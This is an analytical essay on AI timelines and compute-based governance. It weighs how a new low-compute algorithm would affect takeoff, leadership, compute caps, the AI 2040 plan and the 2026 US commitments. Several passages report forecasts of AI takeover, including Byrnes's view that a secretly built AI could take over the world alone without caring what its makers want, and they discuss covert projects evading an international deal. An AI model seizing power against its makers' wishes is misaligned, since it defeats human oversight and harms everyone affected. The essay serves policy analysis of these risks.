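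All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean one good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Several methods support these dates. Extrapolating from the recent improvement in AI's ability to choose good experiments gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating from what AI companies' staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

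The evidence is thinner than this variety suggests, because the METR report on one company was the biggest influence. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to 3. At the low end, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2. Still, the new forecasts aren't a fringe view. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in 2018, now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

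If these forecasts are right, a small team has about a year to get ahead of automated AI research with a new learning algorithm. None of the forecasting methods allows for such an algorithm appearing suddenly, because each extends a trend in LLMs.

### What a new algorithm does inside the model

A new algorithm could cause a one-time jump in the level of software, change the returns to further research, lower the compute needed to train a given system, or do all three.

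A jump in algorithmic efficiency would make automated research arrive sooner. The AI Futures Project's model depends on *effective compute*, which is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose automated research needs 100 times the effective compute of today's best model, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Automated research would then arrive in two years. But if the company with the best model discovers an algorithm that is 1,000 times as efficient, its next training run would have ten times the effective compute needed.

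A small team using the same algorithm with 1,000 times less compute than that company would only match today's best model. It would need a 100,000-fold gain to automate research. The main difficulty for Byrnes's scenario is that a small team has to make up for its lack of compute before it can overtake anyone.

Once AI does the research, a jump in software efficiency also speeds up later research. Suppose the next doubling of efficiency would have taken six months, and a 1,000-fold jump lets the same chips run 1,000 times as many AI researchers. If the new algorithm leaves as much room for improvement as the old one did, that doubling would take about four hours.

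But the jump may have used up improvements that researchers would otherwise have found later. A 1,000-fold gain is about ten doublings, so the next doubling might be as hard as the eleventh would have been without the jump. It would take about six days if r is 2, and almost three years if r is 0.8.

The limits Trammell describes also make four hours unrealistic. If the number of researchers rises from 10,000 to 10 million but only 100,000 can do useful work at once, research goes ten times as fast and the doubling takes 18 days, which would still be extraordinarily fast.

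A change in the returns could matter as much as a jump. If a new field full of easy improvements raised r from 0.8 to 1.2, a 1,000-fold improvement would take 3.1 years instead of 12.3. The new algorithm could also lower r. If it soon got close to its maximum efficiency, as Byrnes thinks the core algorithm of LLMs did, progress would level off early, but perhaps only after the system was superintelligent. A bypass therefore doesn't need a high r to produce superintelligence.

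An algorithm that needs less compute would weaken the two obstacles Forethought takes most seriously: the limited number of experiments a company can run at once and the months it takes to train each new system. If the algorithm needed 1,000 times less compute, a data center that can now run one full-size experiment could run 1,000. A three-month training run would take about two hours on the same chips if they could divide the work perfectly.

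Many steps of training depend on earlier ones, which limits how much extra chips can speed up a run. If every run took at least a day, 30 rounds of trying something and learning from the result would take at least a month, however many chips a company had. Small teams would benefit more directly, because training would be cheaper. At the 2025 price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $67 million, and one that needs 1,000 times less compute costs about $67,000.

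### Who would be ahead?

| | Outsiders find a low-compute method | People find a method that pays only at scale | Automated researchers find the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Up to two years from unimpressive to superintelligent, by Byrnes's estimate | Limited by full-size training runs, so probably months at least | Probably more than three years of progress in one, if r is high enough |
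| **Number of actors** | One team, then possibly tens of thousands | A handful of companies or governments | A handful, or many more if the method is cheap and gets out |
| **Likely leader** | The discoverers until others copy them, then whoever has the most chips | A company with a very large data center | The company with the best private agents and the most chips |

A team that discovers a low-compute method might not keep its lead for long, because anyone with more chips could run more copies of the resulting AI. *Foom & Doom 1* expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of such AIs by the time somebody invents the method. If the team published the method, the owners of those chips would get most of the benefit.

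The team could keep its method secret and try to reach superintelligence before anyone else learned of it. Byrnes thinks the AI itself would then have the decisive advantage, because he expects it to be powerful enough to take over the world alone and not to care what its makers want.

If a new method helped only at large scale, its history would look more like the Transformer's. Google researchers invented the Transformer, but OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. An outside team with such a method would need a partner, and that partner would have most of the bargaining power. *AI 2027* would then need few changes. A different company might lead and the jump would be steeper, but a few companies with huge data centers would still be racing each other.

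Automated researchers would probably give the lead to the company that runs the most of them, but theft could erase that lead. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Only a few governments and companies could use a stolen recipe that needs a giant data center. But if the recipe needed little computing power, almost anyone could use it, and automated research would lead to the same enforcement problem as a bypass.

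### Rules based on training compute

Many rules for advanced AI rely on training compute to determine which systems to monitor or forbid. The table compares how well several rules would work in each outcome.

| Rule | Low-compute method from outsiders | Method that pays only at scale | Method from automated researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of large training runs | Misses it | Works | Shows large runs, but not the research between them |
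| Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | Misses anything below the cap | Works | Prevents larger models, but existing ones might still do the research |
| Limits on research | Aimed at the right target, but very hard to enforce | Could delay the discovery | Could work at known companies |
| *AI 2040* | Weak | Good control over legal projects | Good while the deal lasts |
| 2026 US commitments | Don't apply | Apply only at the six companies | Depend on what the auditors examine |

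Rules that require developers to report large training runs are useful when such runs are rare and dangerous systems can't be built without them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would rise from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. A regulator could have hundreds of systems to examine and still never hear about Byrnes's, which would use 1/5,000 of the threshold compute.

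Eth and Davidson see a similar problem with automated research, where fast software progress would soon make compute-based measures outdated for the leading companies. So they want regulators to follow companies' research as it happens and test the best systems the companies use internally. Regulators could do this at a handful of companies, but not for thousands of people experimenting with small models.

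*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal that Forethought discusses, is much stricter. It would forbid training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. That would stop an early brain-like system that needed 1,000 lifetimes of compute, or 3×10²⁶ FLOP. Greenblatt expects a system like this to come first.

But the cap would not stop a training run that used one human lifetime's worth of compute (3×10²³ FLOP) or the 2×10²² FLOP that Byrnes expects. Cannell's estimate for human-level training ranges from the cap to 100 times the cap. To cover Byrnes's system, the agreement would have to forbid training runs that cost $13,000.

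Ordinary algorithmic progress would also weaken a cap over time. The proposal assumes that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. It concludes that a cap isn't enough and that governments must also ban research on better algorithms, although it calls such a ban "controversial and normally a bad idea".

Forethought argues that scale-dependence makes the ban less necessary. Most past improvements to LLM pretraining became valuable only because companies kept using more compute. If a cap stopped that growth, fewer such improvements would be valuable, and those that were would be harder to notice in small experiments. A comparison of three rates of progress shows that the difference is large.

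| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the rate includes | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP does what 10²⁶ does now |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | The proposal's assumption | 4 |
| 1.57× | Public recipes and data since GPT-2, from Patel and Han's small models | 10 |
| 1.09× | Scale-independent algorithms only, from Gundlach's team | 53 |

The last rate leaves out better data and post-training, so 53 years is too optimistic. Ten years is more believable, and is still more than twice as long as the proposal assumes. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms improve only as investment in compute grows, so a cap would work even better.

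All of these rates describe gradual improvements to LLMs, though. A brain-like algorithm could get past the cap as soon as it worked, and the cap might even encourage people to look for one. At the 2025 price, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $670,000, so a small team with some funding could legally train a model as large as any company's. Companies that could no longer gain from scaling would put more money and talent into algorithms that work below the cap. Their researchers would have less compute for experiments, but Byrnes doesn't think they need much.

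### Could anyone limit the research itself?

Byrnes thinks that once somebody has discovered and developed the new method, tens of thousands of actors all over the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He thinks a government would be only slightly safer if it knew where every giant data center was and what code each one ran.

The alternative is to stop people from finding the method. Byrnes says regulating people who play with toy models and post the results online is "a hell of an ask", and he considers it too unlikely to be worth discussing.

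Byrnes also worries that campaigns against LLMs could backfire. Researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful can agree with the campaigners that LLMs are bad and present their own work as a safer alternative. He says nearly all such researchers he can think of already describe their work in terms such as "controllability" or "robustness", and he thinks most of them sincerely believe it.

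Forethought and Byrnes disagree less about policy than about which kind of algorithm is coming. If the next big idea resembles the Transformer, a compute cap makes it less valuable and harder to find, and governments don't need to restrict research. If it resembles the brain and runs on a few chips, a cap does little, and only limits on research, which are the hardest to enforce, could delay it. The evidence from LLMs supports Forethought's view, but all of it comes from the paradigm that Byrnes expects people to replace.

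### Slower algorithms and faster computers

The AI Futures Project has also published *AI 2040*, a recommendation written as a story. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and governments check that everyone follows the rules. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal forbids rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research. If the deal breaks down, the countries destroy the computing power they have added since it began.

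This plan, called Plan A, is close to the opposite of a compute cap because training runs keep growing, from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035, while algorithms improve more slowly. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends the growth in compute as long as the countries prepare to limit it if the deal fails.

Forethought doubts that the slow part would work, because growing compute makes scale-dependent algorithms more powerful and easier to find. The Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM roughly doubled with every tenfold increase in compute. If a new algorithm behaved the same way, its efficiency relative to existing methods would grow 64-fold between 10²⁶ and 10³² FLOP. An algorithm that started out half as efficient as existing methods would be 32 times as efficient by the end.

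With more compute, researchers wouldn't need much skill to notice a better algorithm. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. Even a terrible version might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, where a good one would be 1,000 times as efficient, and somebody would surely notice. More compute could also make entirely new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, so regulators would have more and more to hold back.

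A low-compute method would threaten Plan A in another way, because a secret project could use it. In a discussion under *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, one of the plan's defenders estimated about a 10% chance that a covert project would reach AI better than top experts before 2040 without being detected, and about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or become much weaker. The first estimate is low partly because a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal.

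That could be plenty for a brain-like algorithm. A thirtieth of one 10²⁶ FLOP training run is about 11 human lifetimes' worth of compute, and the leading companies would have far more than that by 2029. Another reader asked whether the estimate allowed for such an algorithm. The defender replied that big jumps in design that work with little compute are rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. The defender would worry more if there were reason to expect more effort to find one under Plan A.

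Plan A probably reduces some of that effort. A company that has to publish its discoveries can't profit from them as much, so it has less reason to race for a new paradigm. But publication would also give a new paradigm to every covert project in the world as soon as someone found it.

This led one reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* to propose nearly the reverse. Only researchers with a security clearance would be allowed to learn about advanced algorithms, and telling anyone else would be a serious crime. The reader pointed out that the US government has restricted what experts may publish about military radar since the Second World War. To prevent an arms race, the US and China would each keep officials and researchers in the other's labs at all times.

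Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was open to stricter rules if they had political support. A third participant argued that if only the two governments knew an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. In that case, the deal would survive only if both feared the AI too much to use it, even while suspecting that the other might. The proposal's author conceded that the discovery would be very bad news even then, and said that the secrecy was mainly meant to delay it.

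Another variant in the same discussion would heavily restrict the supply of chips without restricting algorithms. Its proponent thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Forethought's argument about scale-dependence favors this version over the original plan. Neither plan would do much about an algorithm that runs on chips people already own.

### The US commitments

The rules closest to taking effect don't depend on compute. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

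A rule that names companies has one advantage over a compute threshold, which is that an auditor inside OpenAI or Anthropic could notice a new algorithm, or a sudden increase in what automated researchers achieve, even if no training run was unusually large. That depends on what the companies show their auditors. An auditor who only checked models before release would come in after most of the research was done.

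If an outside team invented a method that helps only at large scale and sold it to one of the six listed companies, the auditors would have a chance to examine it before the full-size training run, but not if the team took it to another company or a foreign government. The list includes none of the startups looking for a different way for AI to learn, such as Safe Superintelligence and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence. The government could add these startups because they are publicly known, but it would first have to identify a team as small as three people with ten rented chips.
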